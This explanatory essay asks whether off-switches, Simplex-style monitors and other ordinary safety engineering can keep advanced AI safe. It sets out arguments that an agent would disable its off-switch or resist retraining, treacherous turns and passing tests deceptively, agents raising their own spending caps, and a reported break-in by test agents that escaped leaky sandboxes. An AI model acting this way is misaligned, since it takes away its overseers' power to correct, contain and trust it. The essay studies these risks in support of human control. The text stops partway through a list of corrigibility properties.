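# Are off-switches and other ordinary safety engineering enough for advanced AI?

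## What ordinary safety engineering does, and what the question is

Safety engineering is the discipline of building and running machines, plants and vehicles so that they do not injure people or cause other serious losses, even when a part breaks or an operator makes a mistake. Engineers work out in advance how a machine could do harm and remove the hazards they can from the design. They put safeguards around the remaining hazards, duplicate the parts whose failure would matter most, test the result, and revise it after accidents. These established methods are ordinary safety engineering, and they include the off-switch, which is any mechanism people can use to stop a system from running. The press and lawmakers usually call an AI's off-switch a kill switch.

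People disagree about whether these methods will keep advanced AI safe. Some think they will, and that stories in which an AI system escapes human control only work by leaving out safeguards that any competent engineer would fit. Others think that a system able to reason about its own safeguards calls for specialised AI safety research, which studies the hazards that come from what an AI system has learned to pursue, including the problem of how to build a system that accepts being stopped. A third group thinks safety engineering is the right discipline but requires far more than an off-switch. Judging between these views requires knowing what the ordinary methods are and the assumptions behind them.

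### A robot behind a fence

The usual precautions for a robot arm that welds car bodies in a factory appear in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes for its inspectors.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The arm can strike a worker, crush one against a post, or throw a workpiece when its gripper fails. Its motions are easy to predict as long as nothing around it changes, but OSHA warns that robot programs often contain movements that occur rarely, so someone who has watched the arm for an hour may still not expect its next move. Before the robot goes into service, a team that includes workers lists every task anyone will perform near it, including changing the lamp overhead, along with the hazards of each task and a measure against each hazard. Engineers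 first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then to fence it off, and then turn to rules, training and protective clothing. Machinery standards class the emergency stop as a supplement to the main safeguards.

The robot arm gets a fence, and a switch on the gate stops the arm when the gate opens. The stop has to leave the arm in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing harm. Cutting the power may not be enough, because OSHA points out that a loss of hydraulic pressure can drop an arm onto a worker. In the safe state, the arm is therefore stationary and held in place by something other than the hydraulics.

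An emergency stop, the red button on the wall, halts all motion at once, and the robot arm stays halted until a person deliberately resets it. An interrupt is a temporary halt after which the system may resume. OSHA describes one called monitored standstill, in which the motors keep their power while sensors detect a person in the space, and the arm resumes by itself once the space is empty. Automatic resumption can be dangerous. In one of OSHA's accident examples, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, the robot resumed its path, and the arm struck the worker, even though no component had failed.

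Override means replacing the system's chosen action with one chosen by a person or a simpler controller. A technician working inside the fence switches the arm to manual mode and drives it from a hand-held panel, so her commands replace the program's. The panel has a three-position switch that she must hold in the middle. The arm stops if she lets go or clenches her hand, because a frightened person is likely to do either. While she drives it, the arm moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. A fallback mode is a simpler way of operating that a system enters when something goes wrong. For example, an arm may slow to a crawl when a scanner detects somebody too close.

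A watchdog timer deals with a computer that freezes. The robot's controller has to send a short signal, often called a heartbeat, to a separate timer at fixed intervals. If no signal arrives, the timer runs out and stops the arm, even if the controller can't report the fault. But the timer won't stop the arm if the controller sends its heartbeat on time while commanding the wrong motion.

Redundancy means fitting more than one part for the same job. If either of two switches on the gate can stop the arm, the worker is still protected when one sticks. The benefit depends on the switches failing independently. If both came from the same bad batch, or the same coolant leak corrodes both, a single cause disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This is the normal case in software, because two copies of a program contain the same bug. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on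 autonomous vehicles, argues that simply duplicating components that have learned their behaviour from data leaves them open to shared design faults, and that the remedy is to use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor for the same job. The robot cell has a similar safeguard, a limiting device that stops the arm at the edge of its permitted space and works independently of the program that moves it.

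None of this makes the cell perfectly safe. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many of the accidents happened during installation, programming and maintenance, when people have to be inside the fence and some of the safeguards may be off.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

A saw is safe once its blade stops, and a welding arm is safe once it stops and brakes hold its joints. But shutting everything down on an aircraft in flight would cause an accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers, distinguish machines by where they can safely wait. A car can stop at the side of the road, and a helicopter-like craft can land. A fixed-wing aircraft needs a circle it can keep flying, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. For a machine that can't simply be shut down, an off-switch is useful only if it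 switches to a safe fallback that someone has built in advance.

Even where stopping is safe, it takes time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They distinguish the states in which no harm has occurred from the smaller set in which harm can still be avoided indefinitely. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, travelling at speed *v* and able to brake at a rate *a*, this smaller set contains the states where *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. A car doing 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. A safeguard that acts only when the car is visibly about to crash acts too late, and the same problem arises with any hazard that builds up faster than people can respond to it.

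### A simple controller behind a capable one

Engineers often want to use a controller that works very well but that nobody can prove safe. Neural networks are the obvious example today, though the problem is older. The best-known solution is the Simplex architecture, part of a family of methods called runtime assurance. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a toy example.

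Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that she cannot verify and a slow one that she has proved correct. She runs the fast program in a compartment where it can rearrange the items on the list but cannot add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the fast program produces a correct list before a timer runs out, she uses that list. Otherwise, the slow program does the sorting. The combined system always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program. Sha remarks that this would hold even if a human being took the fast program's place.

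It is often possible to check that a command will leave a physical machine in a state from which a simple controller could still rescue it, even though there is usually no way to check that the command is correct.

1. Engineers mark out a safe region, the set of states that exclude the accident. Inside it they mark out a smaller recovery region, which *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, defines as the states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine within the safe region.
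2. The capable, untrusted controller proposes a command.
3. A monitor computes the state the machine would reach if it carried out that command.
4. If that state lies in the recovery region, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If it does not, a switch discards the command and gives control to the simple controller.
6. A release rule settles when the capable controller gets control back. It may be as soon as the danger has passed, or only after a set time or a reset by a human operator.

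The guarantee follows by induction. The machine starts in the recovery region, and at every step either the proposed command or the simple controller keeps it there, so it never leaves. The proof doesn't depend on how the capable controller works, so Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers can replace or retrain that controller without repeating the proof. Their main caveat is that the proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine and no longer holds when the real machine differs enough from the model.

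In the welding cell, a learned motion planner would propose a path, and the monitor would calculate whether the arm could still brake before reaching the nearest person. Some aircraft already use this kind of design. The Boeing 777, as Sha describes it, has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. In another case, the untrusted controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

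Auto GCAS also required much design work beyond the switching logic. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked their requirements, putting first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn it off, so the designers had to find out how late a recovery could begin. They had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they must, and concluded that an automatic recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance.

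Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) later showed, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, that checks at run time can replace the original requirement to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, extended the design to vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind today's chatbots. In their scheme, the foundation model interprets the scene and suggests plans but does not directly control the machine. A monitor and a verified safe controller stand between any learned controller and the motors.

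The induction covers every possible command, including the worst one, so it holds whether a bad command comes from a bug or from a plan. But it rests on two conditions. Someone must be able to define the unsafe states in terms a monitor can measure, and the capable controller must be able to affect the world and the monitor only through commands the monitor checks. Sha lists a version of the second condition, called protection, which requires that faults in the complex component not corrupt the simple one. Some designs meet it by putting the simple controller on a separate chip, as *S3A* (2012) describes. Both conditions are realistic for a welding arm, whose unsafe states can be defined by distances and speeds and whose only outputs are motor commands. It is much less clear that they hold for software that writes other software.

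In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) identify a similar limit from within safety engineering. They write that traditional practice assumes a responsible human to fall back on, behaviour regular enough to test, a well-defined environment, and a complete specification before the machine goes into service. An automatic emergency brake already violates the first assumption because it must act faster than any driver could. They accept the Simplex design as a solution for a rather small class of systems, but doubt that it would work for systems that keep learning and act on their own in open environments.

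### The AI side of the comparison

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, often billions of them, which a training procedure has adjusted using data. Programmers write the procedure and choose the data, but they do not write the rules the model ends up following. They can inspect the numbers but cannot tell from them what the model will do in a new situation.

Training by reward is one such procedure. The model tries something, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and the procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers therefore control the behaviour only indirectly, through the score they choose. If the score for the welding arm is finished parts per hour, the arm may learn a fast path close to the fence that nobody intended. Specialised AI safety research is largely about the gap between what a score measures and what people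 wanted.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps toward a goal. The model receives a description of the task and produces an action, such as running a command or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. An off-switch is anything that stops this cycle. Stopping it is easy when the agent runs on one computer, but may not be when it runs as a service across many.

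A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a computer with no network connection, in which an agent can act without consequences outside. It serves the same purpose as the fence around a robot cell. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend sandboxes to contain agents' mistakes. Their companion report on managing agents sets out ten principles, and the engineer in charge of the robot cell would recognize several of them, including interruptibility, runtime assurance, human oversight and least privilege, the old security rule of giving a component only the access its task requires.

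### Three readings of "enough"

The claim that ordinary safety engineering is enough can mean at least three things, and the answer differs from one to the next.

"Enough" may mean enough for today's systems, and there is a good deal of agreement about this case. Casper and colleagues, drawing on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives for developers to use those methods. But they don't claim this for all incidents, and they describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as already a major challenge for safety testing that needs new research. A defender of ordinary engineering can fairly say that it is enough for most of today's problems, though perhaps not all of them.

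"Enough" may mean enough for systems more capable than their operators, for example at planning or at finding weaknesses in software. This is the reading that people dispute. The fence around the robot works because its designers understand everything the arm can do, and the arm cannot study the fence. People disagree about whether the methods would still work without that advantage, and whether careful engineers can keep it by limiting what a system can reach, and a clean record with today's systems does not settle either question.

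"Enough" could also mean enough without any new research. It is hard to find anyone who defends that claim literally, and the engineers cited above reject it. Rueß and Burton wrote in 2022 that no adequate safety engineering framework existed for the coming generation of AI systems. Four years later, Zheng and colleagues still list as open problems how to specify what such a system should do, how faithfully a simplified model represents the real one, and how to certify a system that changes over its lifetime. The remaining dispute is over what kind of research is needed. One answer is more of the familiar engineering, with better monitors, specifications and tests. The other is that some of the research must address what AI systems come to pursue, a question engineers have not had to ask about machines such as welding robots.

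The answer can differ between these readings. An engineer may say that known methods would have stopped last year's incidents, and a critic may say that the same methods will fail against a system cleverer than its supervisors. Both can be right. Someone could also consistently hold that ordinary methods will be enough for very capable systems, but only after much research has extended them.

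## The view that ordinary safety engineering is enough

People who think ordinary methods will keep advanced AI safe argue mainly that AI is a technology that people build in stages, test and correct, and that it has no purposes except those people give it. If so, the methods that made boilers, cars and aircraft safe should work for AI too. People who hold this view rarely base their case on the off-switch alone.

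### Pinker's argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave one of the fullest statements of this view in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 AI collection *Possible Minds*. He answers the fear that a superhumanly intelligent machine would want to rule people, and the fear that it would pursue some goal people had given it so single-mindedly that it wrecked everything else.

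Pinker responds to the fear of a power-hungry machine by separating intelligence from motivation. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and does not supply the goal itself. People confuse the two because human intelligence came from natural selection, a competitive process that also gave our species a taste for dominating rivals and amassing resources. An engineer building a reasoning machine does not need to give it that taste. Many of Pinker's opponents would accept this argument, but it does not answer their worry that a machine with no wish to dominate could still have reason to resist being switched off, because it could not finish its task once it was off.

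Pinker also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could possess without limit. He describes it as a collection of devices, each with knowledge of some domain. A system gets that knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against the world, and the tests can run only as fast as the real-world processes they involve. If an AI system could go from harmless to all-powerful overnight, engineers would have no time to watch it fail in small ways and fix it. Pinker thinks knowledge grows too slowly for that to happen.

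Pinker makes a bolder argument against the fear that an AI will pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. In one story he discusses, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody mentioned the town. He thinks such stories are self-refuting. He says that choosing the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals and working out what a speaker meant are intelligence itself, not extras that engineers might forget to install. In his view, an AI that could not see that the dam's owners want the town kept dry would be too stupid to outwit anybody.

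Part of this argument has held up well. Unlike the literal-minded genies in stories, today's AI models usually grasp what a request means, including much that the speaker leaves unsaid. But Pinker also separates intelligence from motivation, which undermines his conclusion, because a system could then fully understand that people want the town left dry and still have learned to pursue something else. His conclusion requires the further premise that developers will either train the right goals into the system or notice in time that they haven't.

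He expects them to notice because an AI depends on people. Without their cooperation, he argues, even an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". People would have to give it faster processors, a power supply and robotic limbs. He also advises against building a computer that is malevolent, always on and tamperproof.

The other reason is the record of safety engineering. By Pinker's figures, death rates from accidents in industry, the home and transport have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and changing regulations, devices and designs. He sees no reason why the same societies would hand control of the physical world to an untested machine.

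The fall in deaths is evidence that rich societies will keep spending on safety once they care about it. But Pinker attributes the fall partly to regulation, so anyone who cites the figures as a reason not to regulate AI developers leaves out part of his argument. The improvement also depended on people surviving accidents and learning from them, and the figures don't show whether that will be possible with AI.

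### LeCun's jetliners

Yann LeCun compares AI safety with ordinary engineering more directly. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the alignment problem, or how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. LeCun replied on social media that nobody "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets either, and that engineers make them reliable by continually refining them.

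In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, LeCun said that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). Jetliners are that safe because engineers have worked on their reliability for decades, and he expects AI to become safe in the same way. He also expects engineers to have time for this work, since he thinks machines will reach the level of a rat or a cat before they reach ours.

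LeCun's view is a forecast about machines that don't exist yet. The risk of flying is small because of decades of work that has yet to be done for the AI systems he has in mind. Thompson raised a different objection, that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world and AI is hardly regulated. LeCun answered that AI products for medical diagnosis and driver assistance also have to pass careful testing and win approval from government agencies. Chatbots don't, he said, because the risk of major harm from them is small. The medical and driving products each have one job, so it is fairly clear what a test should measure, but a general-purpose agent has no single job to test.

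One of those products, automatic emergency braking, is LeCun's best example of AI and safety engineering working together. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how a neural network recognises an obstacle and the car brakes by itself. LeCun credits the technology with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions. The study behind that figure dates from 2015 and covers low-speed systems and rear-end crashes, so it supports a narrower claim than his. Still, engineers have put a learned component that nobody fully understands into ordinary cars, and it prevents crashes. It succeeds largely because the network can do nothing except apply the brakes.

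### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun wants to replace the technology behind today's AI, which he does not think developers can make safe by adding a switch. Today's chatbots and agents run on large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word of a text and then produce answers one word at a time. Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), a podcast interview, lists among his positions that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe.

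LeCun's reason, given in the 2025 interview, is that an LLM's only objective is whatever the user types, which is a very weak specification because its effect depends entirely on the model's training. Developers can improve the model's answers by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of good answers. But LeCun told Manyika that people can ask infinitely many questions, so there will always be unusual ones that the examples did not cover, and on these a system that seemed brilliant suddenly talks nonsense. He was speaking of competence, but the same gap would also affect safe behaviour. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are safe by design and not by fine-tuning.

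LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, proposes a design centred on a learned world model. Given the current state of the world *s* and a possible action *a*, the model *f* predicts the next state, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*). Applying it repeatedly predicts where a sequence of actions would lead. People supply an objective and guardrails. The objective is a function *C* that is low when the task is done, and the guardrails are conditions that a plan must satisfy. The system searches for the sequence of actions that makes *C* as small as possible without breaking a guardrail, then carries it out. LeCun calls this safe by construction because the system can only pursue its objective within the guardrails.

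Suppose such a planner controlled the welding arm. Its objective would be to minimise the number of welds left to do, and a guardrail might require every predicted position of the arm to be at least half a metre from any person. The planner would try out sequences of movements in its world model, discard any that bring the arm too close to someone, and choose the quickest of the rest, so it would never trade a worker's safety for a faster weld.

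The Simplex architecture checks the capable controller from outside, while LeCun puts the check inside the search. A planner that accounts for the guardrail can find a good plan that satisfies it, whereas a controller that doesn't will keep triggering its monitor and handing over to the backup. But LeCun's approach makes safety depend on the learned world model, and his guarantee holds only as far as that model predicts correctly. If it predicts that a worker will stand still and she steps forward, a machine following a plan that satisfied the guardrail in the model can still hit her.

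Searching thoroughly for the best plan makes such errors more likely to matter. If the world model wrongly predicts that a plan will be fast and safe, the planner will often choose it over plans whose outcomes the model predicts correctly. Engineers could put a Simplex monitor around LeCun's planner as a second line of defence, and for a robot arm they probably should.

LeCun concedes that designing or training guardrails so that the system does nothing intrinsically dangerous is "not a solved problem", though he does not think it infeasible. The difficulty depends on the job. For the welding arm, the guardrail only has to specify a distance. For an assistant that handles someone's correspondence, it would have to define what counts as deceiving a customer or betraying a confidence, so LeCun faces much the same question as the alignment researchers he criticises. His company, AMI Labs, says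 in *Real World. Real Intelligence* that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", and it lists industrial process control and automation first among their intended uses. These are sensible places to start, because engineers there already know how to define an unsafe state.

LeCun therefore thinks engineering will be enough, but he means engineering for a kind of system that he and others still have to invent. He is much less reassuring about the LLMs that companies are deploying now.

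### Limits that do not depend on what the AI wants

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more specific than Pinker about methods, and their methods don't require a new architecture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean that AI will change the world through people and institutions, who adopt it at their own pace and can stay in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. In slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and the slow spread of those products. He stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product, which gives engineers and regulators time to work.

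Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of control includes much more than having a person approve each action. They borrow fail-safes and circuit breakers from safety engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a known safe state, and a circuit breaker halts a system automatically when it crosses a preset threshold. They also borrow access controls and the principle of least privilege from computer security. They want developers to monitor and audit their systems, and to make a system's actions reversible where they can.

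For example, under least privilege, an agent that pays a company's invoices has access to one bank account with a modest balance and no access to the payroll. A circuit breaker freezes payments if the total for any hour exceeds a set amount, and the fail-safe then leaves the remaining invoices for a clerk to handle in the morning. None of these measures requires anyone to know why the agent has started overpaying. They limit the loss equally well whether it misread a decimal point or learned to steal.

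The strongest point in the case for ordinary engineering is that a company can cap an AI system's spending without a theory of what the system wants. Pinker's argument about motives rather obscures this. The cap works only if the agent cannot change it or the code that enforces it, as with the monitor in the Simplex design. If the company also has the agent maintain the payment software, the agent may be able to raise its own limit.

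Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss misalignment, and regard its catastrophic form as the most speculative of the risks they consider. They expect organisations to demand reliable performance in minor jobs before giving a system important ones. They look for the main defences outside the model, such as better computer security and sturdier infrastructure, which would also help against human attackers. Minor jobs are a good test if the system behaves the same way when the stakes rise. A system that can tell tests from actual use might behave differently, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat that possibility as an engineering problem for developers to look for in their evaluations.

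They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. If they are wrong about this, much of their practical advice would still apply, since measures like a spending cap don't depend on a definition of intelligence. But their confidence that people will stay in control might no longer be justified.

### Davis's switch and Drexler's services

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, defended off-switches in a 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, the book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people might escape their control. Davis wrote that every AI system should have an off-switch within easy reach, and that a system with any tendency to preserve itself should have one it cannot block. He thought this would be easy because people build the machines and can put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the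 power when it receives a signal. He also suggested telling the machine to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable people would have seriously disapproved of, all of them dead so that the machine could not persuade them to change their minds.

The proposal is sound for a robot, because a robot has one body and one power supply, and its builders know where everything is. But software that runs as many copies on rented computers has no single body in which to hide the device.

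Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, would avoid building anything that needs such a switch. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people can have very capable AI as many separate services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit board, with bounded resources and time. Even the work of improving AI could be divided this way. Someone planning a new railway would ask several services for competing plans, ask others to criticise them, and choose one herself. No single system would have a long-term goal that being switched off would stop it from achieving.

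If developers built AI this way, ordinary safety engineering would be much easier, because every service would have a narrow specification and a natural end. But nothing forces them to choose Drexler's safe way of organising AI over a more convenient one. A customer who wants a railway may prefer a system that does the whole job on its own, and developers now sell agents that work through long tasks with little supervision.

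### Premises that have dated

Pinker wrote in 2019 that AI systems could handle only problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, enormous training sets, an unchanging environment and no need for stepwise or abstract reasoning. That is no longer true. Even LeCun, a strong critic of LLMs, said in a speech at a United Nations event in 2026, reproduced in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), that AI systems now pass the bar exam, solve mathematical problems and write code. He added that in coding and mathematics they can even invent new things "a little bit", because a computer can check a program or a proof automatically. In other areas, he maintains, LLMs mostly store knowledge and repeat it, and he does not expect human-level intelligence within two or three years.

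LeCun may be right about the physical world, where nobody yet has a domestic robot, but coding is an awkward exception to his case because the sandbox, monitor and access controls meant to contain an AI agent are all software. A system that is bad at physical tasks can still be good at finding flaws in that software. Automatic checking of code also weakens Pinker's point that knowledge grows only as fast as events in the physical world, since a program can test thousands of pieces of code in the time a chemist takes to run one experiment.

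LeCun's reassurance in July 2025 that LLMs had been around for years without causing much harm is now out of date too. A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents were "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done exactly what people asked, and that the sandboxes meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

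If LeCun is right about the cause, the incident supports his view of engineering and counts against part of Pinker's. Pinker expected a system clever enough to be dangerous to be clever enough to understand what people meant. These agents were able to break into Hugging Face's computers, and presumably nobody at OpenAI meant them to do that. Either they misjudged what people wanted, or they understood it and went ahead anyway. The attack was not an attempt to gain power, so it doesn't count against Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation. It does weaken his claim that an AI is helpless without human cooperation, because the agents got in without Hugging Face's consent, although AI systems still depend on people for chips and electricity. The incident is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the agents were still in testing, and the slow spread of products doesn't protect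 against accidents that happen before there is a product.

The argument for ordinary engineering doesn't need the claim that AI is too limited to cause trouble. Spending caps, circuit breakers and the long fall in accident deaths never depended on it. Without that claim, though, the argument relies much more heavily on containment. Its defenders must argue that competent people can build enclosures that contain a system skilled at finding software flaws, and can keep doing so as the systems improve. LeCun may well be right that a better sandbox would have stopped the attack in July, but that doesn't mean the same sandbox would contain the next model.

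## The view that AI needs research beyond ordinary safety engineering

An AI system may have reason to escape even a very good sandbox. People who call for specialised AI safety research want developers to learn how to build systems without such a reason, because they doubt that anyone can keep containing a system that is better than its builders at finding ways around barriers. Their main argument is about goals, though the first doubts about switching machines off had a different source.

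### Turing and Wiener

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, said that machines might come to think better than we do. Even if we kept them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark as a joke with some common sense in it. Turing did not say that the switch would fail, but he seems to have thought that needing it would itself be humiliating.

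In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular idea that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Checkers programs that learned from their own games could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. A machine may also act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished, so they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

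Wiener compared this with ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum output. Its off-switch works throughout, but the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Ordinary engineering could have saved the factory with an automatic limit on stock, but someone has to know in advance which quantity to limit. Wiener advised that when people cannot intervene in time, they should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also thought that no servant, human or mechanical, could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He did not explain why a machine with no ambitions of its own would disobey.

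### How a safeguard becomes an obstacle

The central argument for specialised research starts from the fact that a capable AI agent can have a model of its own off-switch. A boiler, by contrast, has no model of its relief valve and does nothing to stop the valve from opening when the steam pressure rises high enough.

1. The agent predicts what would follow from each action open to it and chooses the action that best serves its goal.
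2. Its predictions are good enough to cover the off-switch and the people who might use it.
3. For most goals, the agent will achieve less if those people stop it.
4. Other things being equal, an action that makes a stop less likely therefore serves the goal better.
5. If the agent finds such an action, and the action costs less than it gains, the agent takes it.

None of these steps requires the agent to fear death or want power. Suppose an agent expects to produce 100 units of whatever it is after if it keeps running, and there is a 20 percent chance that its operators will stop it before it has produced any. If it leaves the switch alone, it loses 20 units on average. The agent therefore does better by disabling the switch if the effort is equivalent to losing 5 units, but not if it is equivalent to losing 30. In general, the agent does better by disabling the switch when *pV* > *c*, where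 *p* is the chance of a stop, *V* is what the agent would lose by it, and *c* is the effort of preventing it, measured in the same units as *V*.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the argument its best-known early form. Omohundro (2008) claimed that without special precautions, even a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot would copy itself onto other machines and resist being turned off, since it could not play chess while off. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he discussed some barriers that engineers might use to stop such a system from changing its own code. If the operating system blocks access to the code, the system has a reason to look for a way round the block. If its designers give it an aversion to editing itself, it can build a second program to do the editing. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that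 his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the logic about the chess robot, though it is much harder to say which real systems fit the argument's first step.

Nick Bostrom generalised the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system's only goal might be to calculate digits of pi. Pinker also separates intelligence from motivation, but he finds this reassuring. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation. The pi system would not value survival for its own sake, but it could calculate more digits if it kept running. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for such tendencies because it suggests an inner urge. People have no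 drive to file tax returns, but they file them because not doing so would interfere with their other goals.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In his thought experiment, as the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* retells it, someone tells a robot to fetch a cup of coffee, and the robot disables its off-switch so that nothing can interfere.

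Bostrom thought that software would often have a stronger reason to protect its goals than to protect itself. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, if the others keep pursuing the same goal. But if its developers retrain it to pursue something else, its present goal is less likely to be achieved. Ordinary safety engineering depends on revising a machine after it has gone wrong. An agent of the kind Bostrom describes would have reason to prevent the revision, even if it understood that its developers had meant to give it a different goal.

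An advanced AI might also have reason to hide that it needs correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues describe an agent that pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to escape correction, and then pursues its own. Bostrom had called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Unlike a welding arm, such an agent could behave well in tests in order to pass them, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it will behave later.

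Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future, so it barely applies to the kind of service Drexler proposed, which translates one document and then ends. It also assumes that the agent weighs consequences consistently and can do something about the switch. Philosophers have since proved theorems about when such an agent would resist shutdown, critics have disputed their assumptions, and laboratories have tested real models.

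### Why not build a stronger fence?

A safety engineer could accept the inequality *pV* > *c* and conclude that the job is to raise *c*. If the switch is on separate hardware that the agent cannot reach, the agent may be unable to disable it and will carry on with its work. The Simplex architecture depends on a similar separation.

Soares and colleagues answer that a more capable agent will find easier ways past a barrier, including some that its builders did not imagine. They cite a small example from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many designs and keeps the best, to produce a circuit that generates a regular signal, called an oscillator. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio aerial and picked up oscillations from nearby computers. The algorithm had no model of its designers and no goal of defeating them.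 The example shows only that a search can exploit a physical channel that people have overlooked, but that is reason to doubt that anyone has listed all the ways out of a sandbox.

Their more basic objection is that nobody should build a machine that searches for ways to defeat its operators, even if they expect the search to fail. They compare such a machine to a toaster that burns bread. A sensible designer would fix the heating coil rather than add a refrigerating element to counteract it.

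The approach Soares and colleagues take is closer to ordinary safety engineering than it may look. OSHA's order for a robot cell is to design out hazards first and add fences second, and they apply the same order to an agent's incentives. A defender of fences can't easily object to that principle. But while engineers know how to remove a sharp edge from a machine, nobody had shown how to remove an incentive to avoid shutdown without creating another problem.

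### Four properties of a corrigible agent

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down, or to help them do so. Soares and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and at Oxford, say a corrigible agent must meet at least four requirements. Such an agent might, for example, manage a company's computers.

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. When an administrator starts to shut it down, it doesn't lock her account.
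- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It doesn't leave a fault out of its weekly report because the fault might lead them to stop it.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them. If the shutdown command stops working after an update, it reports this.
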